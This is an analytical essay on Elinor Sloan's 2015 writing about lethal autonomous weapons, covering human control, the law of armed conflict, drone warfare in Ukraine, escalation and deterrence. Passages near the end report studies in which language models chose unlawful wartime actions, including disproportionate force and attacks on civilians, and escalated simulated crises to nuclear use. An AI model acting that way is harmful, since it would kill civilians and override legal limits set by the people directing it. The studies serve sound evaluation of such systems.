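# Elinor Sloan on lethal autonomous weapons: human control, command and deterrence

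## Who is Elinor Sloan, and what does Sloan mean by an autonomous weapon?

Elinor Sloan is a professor of international relations at Carleton University in Ottawa who writes on military strategy, defence policy and the technology of war. In 2015 Sloan wrote about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The armed drones that the United States was then flying over Pakistan and Yemen do not meet this definition, because a human operator decides on each shot. Since 2014 states have debated whether armies should hand that decision to machines. The debate takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Sloan's writing on the question is brief, and nearly all of it dates from a single year.

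### Career and writings

After the Royal Military College of Canada, Sloan served as a logistics officer in the Canadian Armed Forces and later took a doctorate at Tufts University. According to Carleton University's *Sloan, Elinor*, she joined Carleton in 2002 after six years in Canada's Department of National Defence, where she analysed US defence policy and advanced military technologies. Her books include *The Revolution in Military Affairs* (2002), *Security and Defence in the Terrorist Era* (2005), *Military Transformation and Modern Warfare* (2008) and the textbook *Modern Military Strategy* (2012). Robotics looks like a side interest. The second edition of the textbook, Sloan (2017), *Modern Military Strategy*, has chapters on sea, land, air, nuclear, cyber and space power but none on robots. For journalists seeking comment, Carleton University's *Elinor Sloan* lists her subjects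 as defence policy, procurement, shipbuilding, the Arctic, NATO and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command.

Sloan's known statements on robotic weapons are a talk, a journal article, a press interview and a book chapter. The talk was at the Kingston Conference on International Security in Ontario, held on 11–13 May 2015, which was about robotics and military operations. The programme lists her on the closing panel, on policy recommendations. "Robotics at War" appeared that autumn in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. In March 2016 she spoke to CBC News about whether Canada should buy armed drones. The book chapter appeared in May 2018. She also testified on the defence of North America to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence in 2014. Carleton's selection of her publications runs to March 2025 and includes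 no title on autonomy after the *Survival* article.

Sloan's chapter dates from the 2015 conference, although the book it opens, Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal's *Robotics and Military Operations*, a US Army War College volume, is dated May 2018 on its title page. The chapter's newest source is a newspaper story of 22 April 2015 about a Canadian-made drone that might hunt submarines. Another contributor, Tony Battista, cites an article from June 2015, so at least one chapter was updated after the conference, but Sloan's endnotes show no sign of this. The biographical note at the back of the book is also out of date, since it lists *Modern Military Strategy* as a 2012 title although the second edition had come out in March 2017. The chapter is therefore good evidence of what Sloan thought in the spring of 2015, but it doesn't show what Sloan thought three years later.

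The chapter and the article are closely related. Carleton University (2015) announced "Robotics at War" on 1 October 2015 with a quotation about technical advances that have "raised the prospect that lethal remote-controlled systems will become increasingly autonomous". The chapter contains the same sentence, without the hyphen, and the same comparison between the arrival of robots in war and the arrival of aircraft a century earlier. This overlap does not prove that the two texts agree throughout. The announcement gives no definitions, so the chapter is the better source for them.

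### From remote control to the self-deciding machine

Sloan takes her definition of a robot from Peter W. Singer, the author of *Wired for War* (2009) and a keynote speaker at Kingston (not the moral philosopher of the same name). Singer defines a robot as a machine that can sense its surroundings, decide how to respond using a processor or artificial intelligence, and carry out that response with tools of some kind. Sloan sees the second step as the new part, because machines are beginning to make more of the decisions that human operators used to make.

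Remote-controlled weapons are at one end. Sloan also calls them "tethered" because a communications link ties each one to a person who decides whether to fire. Sloan's example is the Reaper, an armed American drone. Most unmanned systems of the time worked this way. CNAS's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), an explainer from a Washington think tank, described the machines used in Iraq and Afghanistan as generally remote-controlled, with limited automation for functions like take-off and landing.

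The next category is semi-autonomous systems, which the Pentagon's 2013 planning document for unmanned systems calls "self-directed", a term Sloan adopts. People program these machines to perform specific actions without outside control. The Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft, normally flies under an operator thousands of miles away, but it can also fly itself within a patrol area that its operators have marked out. The same aircraft can therefore switch between remote-controlled and semi-autonomous flight, which helps explain why Sloan places the categories on a continuum. The lethal example is the cruise missile. As Sloan describes it, the missile searches, evaluates and decides to engage on its own after launch, within constraints that people programmed beforehand.

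The fully autonomous or "self-deciding" machine, again a Pentagon term, is at the far end of the scale. In Sloan's account, it would have no preprogrammed response or goal. It would look for the best solution in unforeseen situations, learn from what it sensed, and choose its own goal. Following a 2014 Canadian Army study, she adds that the robot's actions would originate in the robot and reflect its own ends. She names no existing machine of this kind, and in 2015 she wrote that lethal ones were "at least several years" from the field.

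Others at the same conference set a much lower bar for autonomy, with definitions that don't require a machine to have ends of its own. *Colloquium Brief*, a summary of the proceedings (Bunker, 2015), gives one working definition as a system's ability to perform certain functions independently. Simon Monckton, a Canadian defence scientist whose chapter follows Sloan's in Braun and colleagues, treats autonomy as a judgment about how much help a machine needs, given its mission, mechanism and surroundings. A drone that needs no help in open air might need a lot in a street.

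Sloan treats lethality and autonomy as separate properties. The Predator, an earlier American drone, flew over the Balkans in the mid-1990s as a surveillance aircraft and was not armed with missiles until 2001, which made it lethal but no more autonomous. Sloan notes that many platforms can carry both surveillance equipment and weapons, and that what matters is which of these the operators enable for a mission. Her proposed rules depend on both lethality and autonomy.

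### In the loop and on it

The "loop" in this debate is the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a commander goes through in any military action. Getting "inside" an enemy's loop means completing the cycle faster than the enemy does, so that the enemy keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Sloan uses the loop to describe the human's role. With a remote-controlled weapon, the human is *in* the loop and makes each decision to fire. With semi-autonomous machines, the human is *on* the loop, supervising several machines at once and delegating tasks to them. In the wider debate, a human who takes no part once the weapon is active is *out of* the loop.

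Writers disagree about the middle position, in which a human is on the loop. In Sloan's account, such robots "would still need human permission to conduct a lethal strike". Wikipedia's *Lethal autonomous weapon*, in a version of March 2026, gives the more usual meaning, that the human may abort an action. The difference matters if the supervisor is distracted or the enemy jams the link, because a weapon that needs permission will then hold its fire, while one subject only to a veto will go ahead.

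Sloan also uses two terms from the law of armed conflict. Discrimination, also called distinction, is the duty to tell military objectives from civilians and to limit civilian casualties. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. For a machine, discrimination is at least partly a problem of recognition, such as telling a tank from a tractor. Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit, and Sloan calls it a judgment call that depends on context. In Sloan's chapter, any decision to fire must meet both tests, whether a human or a machine makes it.

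### Sloan's terms and the Pentagon's

Sloan had no agreed international definition to work from. In April 2015, as 118 states gathered in Geneva for their second meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", Gubrud (2015) pointed out that the phrase, which the chair of the first meeting had coined, still had no official meaning. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a later survey from the US Air Force's Air University, attributes the UN experts' failure to agree on a definition to political and practical obstacles.

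The United States did have a definition, in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Wikipedia article still presented its wording as current policy in March 2026. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons include human-supervised ones, which can attack without an operator's approval, though an operator can watch them and break off an attack.

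Sloan misreads this scheme on one point. She quotes the directive's rule that "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" may select and engage targets other than humans, and adds in square brackets that these systems are semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that a person has already selected, whereas these systems may select their own. The gloss also conflicts with Sloan's own statement that machines with a human on the loop need permission to kill. Her quotation omits the next part of the 2012 text, which ties the rule to local defence of crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks.

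Sloan's other reading, that the directive "does not address fully autonomous systems", is more defensible. It is fair in her sense of the term, because the directive has no category for a machine that chooses its own goals. But it is wrong in the Pentagon's sense, since the department's definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that nobody supervises. The directive does not forbid such weapons. As the Wikipedia article explains, a weapon that uses kinetic force on targets of its own choosing must be certified as meeting the department's standards.

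Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report on such weapons, uses yet another definition. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the human is out of the loop, or is on the loop but supervises so little that they are effectively out of it. Different authors can therefore classify the same weapon differently.

| What the weapon does | Sloan | Directive 3000.09 | Human Rights Watch |
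|---|---|---|---|
| Fires when a distant operator decides | Remote-controlled | Not autonomous | Not fully autonomous |
| Finds targets, then waits for permission | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not fully autonomous |
| Selects and attacks targets unless a supervisor stops it | Semi-autonomous, by the gloss on the directive | Autonomous (human-supervised) | Fully autonomous if supervision is very limited |
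| Selects and attacks targets within preset limits, unsupervised | Semi-autonomous, like the cruise missile | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Chooses its own goals | Fully autonomous | Autonomous, with no separate class | Fully autonomous |

Sloan's middle class is so wide that it includes both a weapon that needs human approval before every shot and one that nobody can call back, which are opposite cases for human control. This width also affects her claim that lethality and full autonomy had not yet been combined on the battlefield. The claim is safe if full autonomy means choosing one's own goals, but doubtful by the Pentagon directive's test. Many countries already had defences that respond automatically to incoming munitions, which Human Rights Watch classed as precursors. Such a system is autonomous by the directive's test if it picks its own targets and a supervisor can only stop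 it.

Sloan does not always keep to the strict sense. In discussing the speed of future war, Sloan predicts that humans will become the slowest element in the loop and that armed forces will want machines able to make their own attack decisions. Sloan also calls these machines fully autonomous, but the argument doesn't require them to have goals of their own. A missile defence system with one fixed task and no time for human approval would also fit, and the Pentagon had already written rules for weapons like that in 2012.

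## Which decisions to use force does Sloan want people to keep?

Sloan wants a person to make any decision to kill another person. She would let machines take over much of the other work, including surveillance, transport, mine clearance and, in some places, destroying other machines. Near the end of her chapter in Braun and colleagues, her recommendations to the United States and its allies depend on whether a machine is lethal and how autonomous it is. She presents them in prose, but they can be arranged in a grid using those two factors.

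| | Remote-controlled | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlethal | Pursue | Pursue, and often prefer | Pursue |
| Lethal | Pursue on land, at sea and in the air | Only where it is likely to meet nothing but machines | Only where it is likely to meet nothing but machines |
| Lethal, in irregular war and special operations | Use alongside human troops | Not suited | Certainly not suited |

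Sloan is permissive about nonlethal uses because she thinks these machines often do a better job than people. Patrol aircraft can watch territorial waters only now and then, while a fleet of drones could watch them continuously. A semi-autonomous fleet would be better still because it would need fewer people (the US Air Force put the crew behind a single Global Hawk at 300 or more). Governments could also send nonlethal machines when they won't send troops. Sloan suggests using drones to help aid agencies track refugees or to monitor long-running civil strife, as in Sudan.

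This row is less safe than it looks. The volume's editors note in their introduction that armies can adapt fielded robots to lethal tasks fairly easily, and have done so. A government that built fully autonomous nonlethal machines would already have much of what it needed for lethal ones. Sloan also describes exercises in which unmanned aircraft pass targeting information to crewed fighters, which then strike. If the unmanned aircraft were autonomous, a person would still fire, but might be relying on a machine's identification of the target.

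For lethal machines, Sloan's important distinction is between remote control and any greater autonomy. She applies the same rule to semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, so the disputed line between them makes little difference to her advice. The operator's distance doesn't matter to her either. She treats the drone strike as the latest step in a long move away from face-to-face battle that began with the cannon. She answers the worry that distance makes killing too easy with what she calls anecdotal evidence that remote warfare leads to fewer strikes, because lawyers and officials watch the video feeds and veto unlawful attacks.

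### The legal and the ethical argument

Sloan argues that lethal systems without a human tether cannot yet meet the legal requirements of discrimination and proportionality, and that "such artificial intelligence may never be obtainable". Citing a 2013 law article by Chantal Grut, she says it is questionable whether robots will ever be able to tell civilian objects from military targets, as discrimination requires. She acknowledges that some people expect machines to make proportionality judgments one day, but thinks this debatable. She doesn't say what a machine would have to do to show that it met either requirement.

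Sloan writes that however smart a robot becomes, it is "not clear" that a machine could ethically kill a person. She gives no reasons for this doubt, but Bailey (2017) summarises two from other writers in *The Challenges Created by Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, a Canadian Forces College paper that cites Sloan's *Survival* article. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn hold that letting a machine decide to kill someone reduces the victim to an object. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, following Thomas Nagel, thinks that the laws of war presuppose a relationship in which the attacker recognises the person attacked as someone who might have a right to be spared, and a machine cannot recognise anyone in this sense.

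Philosophers disagree about whether killer robots are morally permissible. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that they are, using just war theory, which Sparrow also draws on. Their argument doesn't depend on how many lives robots might save. Sloan's "not clear" therefore described the debate fairly. That uncertainty is a weak reason to bar machines permanently from using force against people, though it may be enough to justify caution while the question is open.

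### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Sloan also reports an argument in favor of robot soldiers, which is that they "will not carry out revenge attacks on civilians, commit rape, or panic" and have no fear, anger, guilt or instinct to save themselves. She attributes this view to others and doesn't endorse it. Lacking guilt is not clearly an advantage, since guilt also restrains soldiers. The absence of these emotions and instincts would remove some causes of war crimes, but it doesn't show that a machine would comply with the law, since a robot could still mistake a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle.

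Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whom Sloan's chapter does not mention, makes the much stronger claim that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that societies which want less unlawful conduct in war should therefore build them. In Bailey's account, Arkin's argument starts from a US Surgeon General's report on American troops in Iraq, which recorded mistreatment of non-combatants, support for torture and a failure to report abuses. Arkin attributes such conduct to human emotion under stress. He argues that a machine would have no such emotions and that its sensors would identify targets better than human eyes. An "ethical governor" would keep its behaviour within limits coded from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin accepts that the machine would not be a moral agent but thinks it wouldn't need to be.

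Ryan Tonkens, a Canadian ethicist, replies that emotion is only one source of atrocities. Others are vague missions, bad rules of engagement and corrupt commanders, and a governor inside the weapon corrects none of them. Tonkens thinks better sensors would not help much either, because most war crimes come from people who think it acceptable to attack civilians, not from people who misidentify them. He adds that a machine incapable of cruelty is also incapable of mercy. Sparrow objects that ethics depends on meaning. To tell murder from lawful killing, an agent has to understand intentions and rights, and coded rules don't supply that understanding.

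Tonkens's reply weakens Arkin's prediction but does not fully refute it, since some crimes do come from panic and rage. A more basic problem with the governor is that programmers would have to write proportionality as a constraint, which Sloan doubts they can do. Arkin asks whether machines would break the law less often than soldiers do, while Sloan asks whether they can meet its requirements at all, so a weapon could meet Arkin's standard but not hers. Sloan does not discuss the comparison with soldiers as a legal standard.

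### Machines against machines

Sloan says leaders should deploy lethal semi-autonomous and autonomous systems "only in closely prescribed scenarios where machines are likely only to encounter other ...". Her example is semi-autonomous "anti-ship missiles" that strike an incoming missile, although she presumably means the interceptors that protect ships, since anti-ship missiles are built to hit ships. Limiting the systems to such scenarios addresses both arguments, because an incoming missile is fairly easy to recognise and nobody dies when a robot destroys it. Sloan thinks most people would accept such an engagement.

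Sloan expects these conditions more often at sea and in the air than on land. On land, commanders will be tempted to send autonomous robots with soldiers as defensive cover. She objects that robots are becoming so lifelike that a machine might not be able to tell one from a human. A simpler objection would have been that soldiers and civilians are usually nearby.

Sloan wants people to do the fighting in irregular war and special operations, supported by nonlethal robots of every kind and remote-controlled weapons. She writes that when a state fights non-state groups, the line between civilian and military is often blurred, and telling combatants from non-combatants matters most. She gives the same reason for special operations, though it fits them less well, since a raid on a known site may involve little doubt about who the enemy is. Sparrow takes a similar position in *Robots and Respect*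 (2016). He judges autonomous weapons unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or urban infantry for the foreseeable future, but finds no proof that they could never be ethical in constrained roles against particular targets.

Wood (2026) acknowledges in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that fighters in irregular war can be hard for a machine to identify. A person who phones in mortar strikes or keeps lookout may be taking a direct part in the fighting, yet not look military on camera. But Wood argues that human soldiers can't identify such people either, and that the law requires both soldiers and machines to hold fire when in doubt. A cautious machine would treat each person as a civilian until that person aimed a weapon at friendly forces. This would avoid many wrongful killings, but the machine would also fail to identify much of the enemy, so it is unclear how often a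 commander would want one.

### What the rule permits: the cruise missile

Sloan says that semi-autonomous machines should operate only where they will probably meet other machines. This rule fits badly with her own example of a lethal semi-autonomous robot, the cruise missile, because armed forces fire cruise missiles at headquarters and airfields, which have people in them. Taken literally, the rule would forbid one of the most familiar weapons in the American arsenal, though Sloan shows no sign of intending this. She also says that semi-autonomous machines need human permission for a lethal strike, yet in her account the missile makes its own decision to kill.

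Suppose a navy programs a missile with the coordinates of an ammunition depot. A person has picked the target, weighed the likely civilian harm and given permission by launching. The missile is autonomous only in finding its way there. The navy then sends another missile to search a stretch of sea for anything with the radar signature of an enemy warship. Its commander has approved a *kind* of target, but the missile selects which ship to hit and when.

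If launching a weapon counts as permission, both missiles meet the requirement, as does every autonomous weapon that a person switches on, so the requirement would exclude almost nothing. If permission means approving a particular target, only the depot missile meets it. The second reading fits Sloan's advice better. On that reading, people may use a missile against a target they have chosen, whether or not it is occupied, and the machine-against-machine rule applies to weapons that choose their own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, makes a similar distinction. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous if it merely navigates by itself or locks on to a predefined target. To accept this reading, Sloan would have to give up her description of the cruise missile as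 making its own decision to kill.

The searching missile is still a problem because a warship is a machine with a crew. Sloan's legal argument might allow the attack, since a warship in open water is easy to identify and has few civilians near it, but her ethical argument would not, because a machine would be choosing to kill sailors. A rule that satisfied both arguments would permit autonomous attacks on very little besides missiles, drones and other uncrewed targets.

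ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a rule similar to Sloan's but reaches the opposite conclusion about warships. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents a person, and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This rule would not protect a tank's crew. The ICRC is concerned that a weapon might strike something the law protects. Unlike a tank, a bus can change status within a day if it carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

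### Recent work on machine judgment

Sloan asked in 2015 whether a machine could ever make the judgments that the law requires. Recent legal writing tends to treat this as the wrong question. The ICRC holds that the law binds the people who plan and launch an attack, and that they cannot leave it to a machine to judge whether the attack is lawful. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, the commander must judge every possible strike when switching it on. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with tight limits on targets, area and time. On this view, better target recognition would help commanders, but they would still have to make the legal judgment themselves.

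Wood agrees that weapons "execute processes" and do not decide anything, but argues that distinction cannot support a general prohibition because it governs attacks, not weapons. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and spares more civilians. This is a difficulty for Sloan, whose rule would exclude the drone and allow the bomb. However, the example assumes that the commander knows the drone's error rate inside a crowded building, and the ICRC doubts that anyone can make that sort of prediction about attacks on people.

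States have moved towards the ICRC's view of who must make legal judgments. The CCW expert group's December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". A later draft also contained practical measures, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists with approval. They include limits on targets, area and duration, a means of deactivating the weapon, and a guarantee that only a human can change its mission. None of the listed measures requires a person to approve each strike, so people would keep fewer decisions than Sloan wants.

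Computer scientists have begun to test how large language models make these judgments. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on wars since 1945 and asked for a course of action. The share of legally compliant decisions ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing the small model to 4-bit precision cut its compliance to 7.5%. The small model's results matter for weapons that must work without a communications link, because they would have to carry their model with them. Disproportionate force was the most common violation (38%), but attacks on protected sites (27%) and indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19%) were together more common. Every model made poorer tactical decisions in insurgencies than in wars between states, which fits Sloan's warning about irregular war,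 although the tactical score measures military quality, not legality.

Proportionality is difficult to score. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of the law. For targets with both civilian and military uses, it records how often a model chooses them but treats the result as a grey zone, because legality depends on a further assessment. Li and colleagues addressed this problem by having three military lawyers turn proportionality into a checklist. Three language models, all of which were also being tested, then applied it as judges. A high score therefore shows agreement with the lawyers' checklist, but Sloan doubted whether any such list could capture the judgment. No soldiers took the test, so we can't use it to check Arkin's claim that machines would do better than soldiers.

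## How does Sloan expect autonomy to affect command, escalation and deterrence?

Sloan expects armed forces to give machines more independence, partly because remote control has practical weaknesses. In her chapter in Braun and colleagues, she notes that a remote-controlled weapon needs a reliable, high-capacity link to its operator. The link can fail by accident, and adversaries are getting better at jamming satellites and launching cyberattacks. A drone that loses contact may be unable to finish its mission.

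Remote control also takes a lot of people. Sloan cites US Air Force estimates of 168 for each Predator, 180 for each Reaper and 300 or more for each Global Hawk. According to Bunker, an Air Force commander at the Kingston conference warned that drones need more people than crewed aircraft do. On land, some US Army leaders thought a brigade could shrink from 4,000 to 3,000 soldiers if trains of semi-autonomous vehicles replaced its supply convoys.

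These figures support the case for robot trucks more than the case for robot weapons, because the brigade's personnel savings come from supply work, which is nonlethal. An aircraft that flew itself would need fewer pilots, but people would still have to repair it and analyze the video it records. Letting it also choose its own targets would reduce staffing very little.

The argument from speed does apply to the decision to fire. If each side is trying to complete the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) first, a remote operator may be too slow to respond to an attack. Sloan concludes that a force without fully autonomous systems "may not be able to compete effectively" with an enemy that has them. She takes this from Jeffrey Thurnher's 2012 article on the law of autonomous targeting and cites no reaction times or battles as evidence.

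Sloan also gives a reason some commanders may resist autonomy, which she credits to Paul Cornish. A machine acting alone might reveal something they need to keep secret, so they may want a constant link to their weapons and want a robot to disengage if the link breaks. An enemy could then stop the robot just by jamming the link, but nobody could call back a robot that kept operating without one.

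### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has borne out Sloan's prediction about jamming. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment describes drones that can complete an attack after Russian jamming has cut the link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, made by a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Its software helps pick out a target, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

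Most of this autonomy covers only the last part of the flight. In June, Valle (2026) explained in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand until they were near the target, when a neural network recognised the object and steered towards it. If the pilot has already chosen the target, jamming has led to automated steering, but a person still makes the decision to kill. Valle thought full autonomy might be technically possible but that armed forces were unlikely to want it, which fits Sloan's view that commanders want to keep control.

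Russia appears to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. According to LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage, so it has some physical evidence but only one side's testimony. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that many such drones were flying over the city and might evade conventional drone detectors.

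In December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that electronic defences over Kyiv were blocking both satellite navigation and radio control of Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. Shaheds with autonomous guidance still got through, he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, and were hitting the city practically "at random". He did not say whether these drones selected targets or only navigated on their own. Either way, the jamming gave Russia a reason to do without the radio link, as Sloan predicted, and the attacks became less discriminate.

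By Sloan's definitions, these drones are only semi-autonomous, because people still set their goals. That level of autonomy has been enough to get around jamming.

### From operator to supervisor

Sloan expects that as machines gain autonomy, a person who now operates one machine will supervise several and still approve their lethal strikes. Eventually, she expects, that person will become the slowest part of the system. She doesn't say how many machines one person could supervise. If ten drones each found a target in the same minute, the supervisor would have six seconds per target, which is too little time to judge the likely harm to civilians. Either the drones would have to wait, losing the advantage of speed, or the supervisor would have to approve every proposed strike. Approving every strike would meet Sloan's requirement for permission but leave the supervisor with little real control.

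This problem is now close at hand. Dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone from a single manufacturer, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as next year.

Sloan thinks armed forces will also need new ways of fighting. She compares robots to tanks early in the Second World War, when Britain and France fitted them into existing methods while Germany combined them with aircraft to create Blitzkrieg. She describes two emerging ideas for using robots. Under the "mothership" concept, armed forces would send out a few valuable machines, each programmed to achieve an objective and return to a central command post. In a swarm, many cheap machines would work independently towards a common goal. Each can do little alone, but when one locks on to an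 objective, it signals the rest and they converge.

Sloan sees the swarm as a return to mass in warfare. Over two centuries, the huge armies of the Napoleonic Wars gave way to small, mobile units. If cheap robots can overwhelm an enemy, numbers matter again. Sloan takes this argument from a 2014 report by Robert Work and Shawn Brimley.

The swarm is also hard to reconcile with Sloan's rule that a person must approve lethal strikes. In her description, the first robot's signal triggers the attack, and she doesn't mention anyone checking it. A commander could save time by approving one attack by the whole swarm instead of each robot's strike, but a single mistaken identification would then send every robot to the wrong place.

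### The operations room

Critics of armed drones argue that remote force makes killing too easy, both because political leaders will use force more readily when their own aviators are safe and because operators and their commanders will be quicker to fire. Sloan responds mainly to the second argument. She says that lawyers and officials watching the video feeds veto unlawful strikes, and that a distant operator isn't caught up in the rush of combat.

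*Armed drones* (Wright, 2016) reports a CBC interview in which Sloan returned to the subject. She and her Carleton colleague Stephanie Carvin both said that drone pilots often don't act alone, and that up to 25 people, including the US president, can be involved in a mission. This shows that many people could object to a strike, but not that they often do. Sloan's evidence for fewer strikes is anecdotal.

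The claim about political leaders is harder for Sloan to answer, because she recommends nonlethal machines partly because governments can send them when they won't send troops. If having no soldier at risk makes leaders more willing to send a surveillance drone, it may also make them more willing to send an armed one. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that unmanned weapons lower the political risk of using force, especially in democracies, and cite war games in support.

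Sloan's reply also depends on someone being able to stop the strike. If a drone chooses its target after losing contact, nobody in an operations room can see the video or call off the attack. Lawyers could still review the mission before launch and limit its area, duration and targets. That would be a real safeguard, but they would be judging a forecast of what the weapon might meet. Sloan's reply therefore works for the remote-controlled drones she was defending but only partly for autonomous ones. It also conflicts with her argument about crews, because some of the people autonomy might save are the ones who could notice a mistake.

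### Escalation between machines

Sloan's chapter doesn't discuss escalation between states. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, took up that question two years later in the journal that had published her article. Both oppose autonomous weapons and belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In their scenario, two hostile swarms operate close together during a crisis, and each must react to signs of attack within a split second or risk being destroyed first. One side's software misidentifies the glint of the sun as a rocket flame and fires, the other side's software fires back, and a war begins without any human decision.

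Altmann and Sauer argue that the nature of military conflict makes it impossible to test or train for such an encounter beforehand, and that nobody could foresee every outcome. They point to civilian cases in which algorithms have interacted badly. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. Automated trading also played an essential part in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed until circuit breakers suspended trading. Rival states have no comparable authority that can halt everyone at once.

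A closer comparison is the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems produced several false alarms of nuclear attack, one of them because someone had accidentally fed a training tape into the system. People were able to check the alarms and hold back because even the fastest missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Autonomous weapons might leave no time to check.

This argument is a serious problem for Sloan's rule, which would confine untethered lethal weapons to encounters with other machines. Altmann and Sauer fear those encounters most. The rule would protect people from being killed by a machine's mistake, but it could also make it easier for such a mistake to start a war. The danger depends on the weapon. An interceptor that can hit only incoming missiles can do little to escalate a conflict, while a swarm that can counter-attack can do much more. Sloan's rule would be safer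 if it allowed only defensive weapons like the interceptor.

The loss of a robot might also cause less anger than the death of a pilot, giving leaders room to back down. But in a brief for Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the law professor Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. She advises states to be wary of systems that are no more accurate than people.

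Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine now fits that description, but it can't show whether such weapons would turn a crisis into a war, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they began to use these drones.

### Deterrence

Sloan is not known to have said whether autonomous weapons would strengthen or weaken deterrence. Her chapter doesn't mention the subject, and neither does Carleton University's summary of "Robotics at War". In the second edition of *Modern Military Strategy*, she pairs deterrence with nuclear weapons in a chapter called "Nuclear Power and Deterrence". Her closest comment on autonomous weapons and deterrence is the sentence about a force that may be unable to compete.

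Readers could draw two inferences from that sentence, though Sloan draws neither. If autonomous weapons keep working under jamming and react faster than people, a state that has them should be harder to defeat, which might discourage an attack. But if every government believes it can't compete without them, each has a reason to build them before its rivals do. Altmann and Sauer report that Work, by then US deputy secretary of defense, came close to this second point in March 2016. He said the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions, then conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider.

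The Kingston conference also produced arguments on both sides, which Bunker's summary does not attribute to Sloan. Robots might improve deterrence by giving better warning of an attack. They might also let states respond in small, graded steps, but with opponents moving so fast, those steps could add up to a major escalation before leaders had time to stop it.

Later writers worry most about the effect on nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack partly through its ability to retaliate after a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could threaten this ability by quickly attacking command systems and the nuclear weapons themselves. Altmann and Sauer add that the mere possibility of such a strike would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if an attacker didn't expect it to succeed. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's report, sees some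 scope for AI to help, because better anomaly detection could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Classical theory predicts that two sides with credible threats will deter each other. When Claude played against itself, both sides were highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 6 but played on until turn 40. Two copies of Gemini, whose credibility was low, used nuclear weapons on the first turn. Three games between models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced are thin evidence about real governments, and they don't involve autonomous weapons. But they give a reason to doubt the first inference from Sloan's sentence, because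 a state can be fully able to carry out its threats and still fail to deter.

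## Does Sloan favour a ban or regulation, and has the view changed since 2015?

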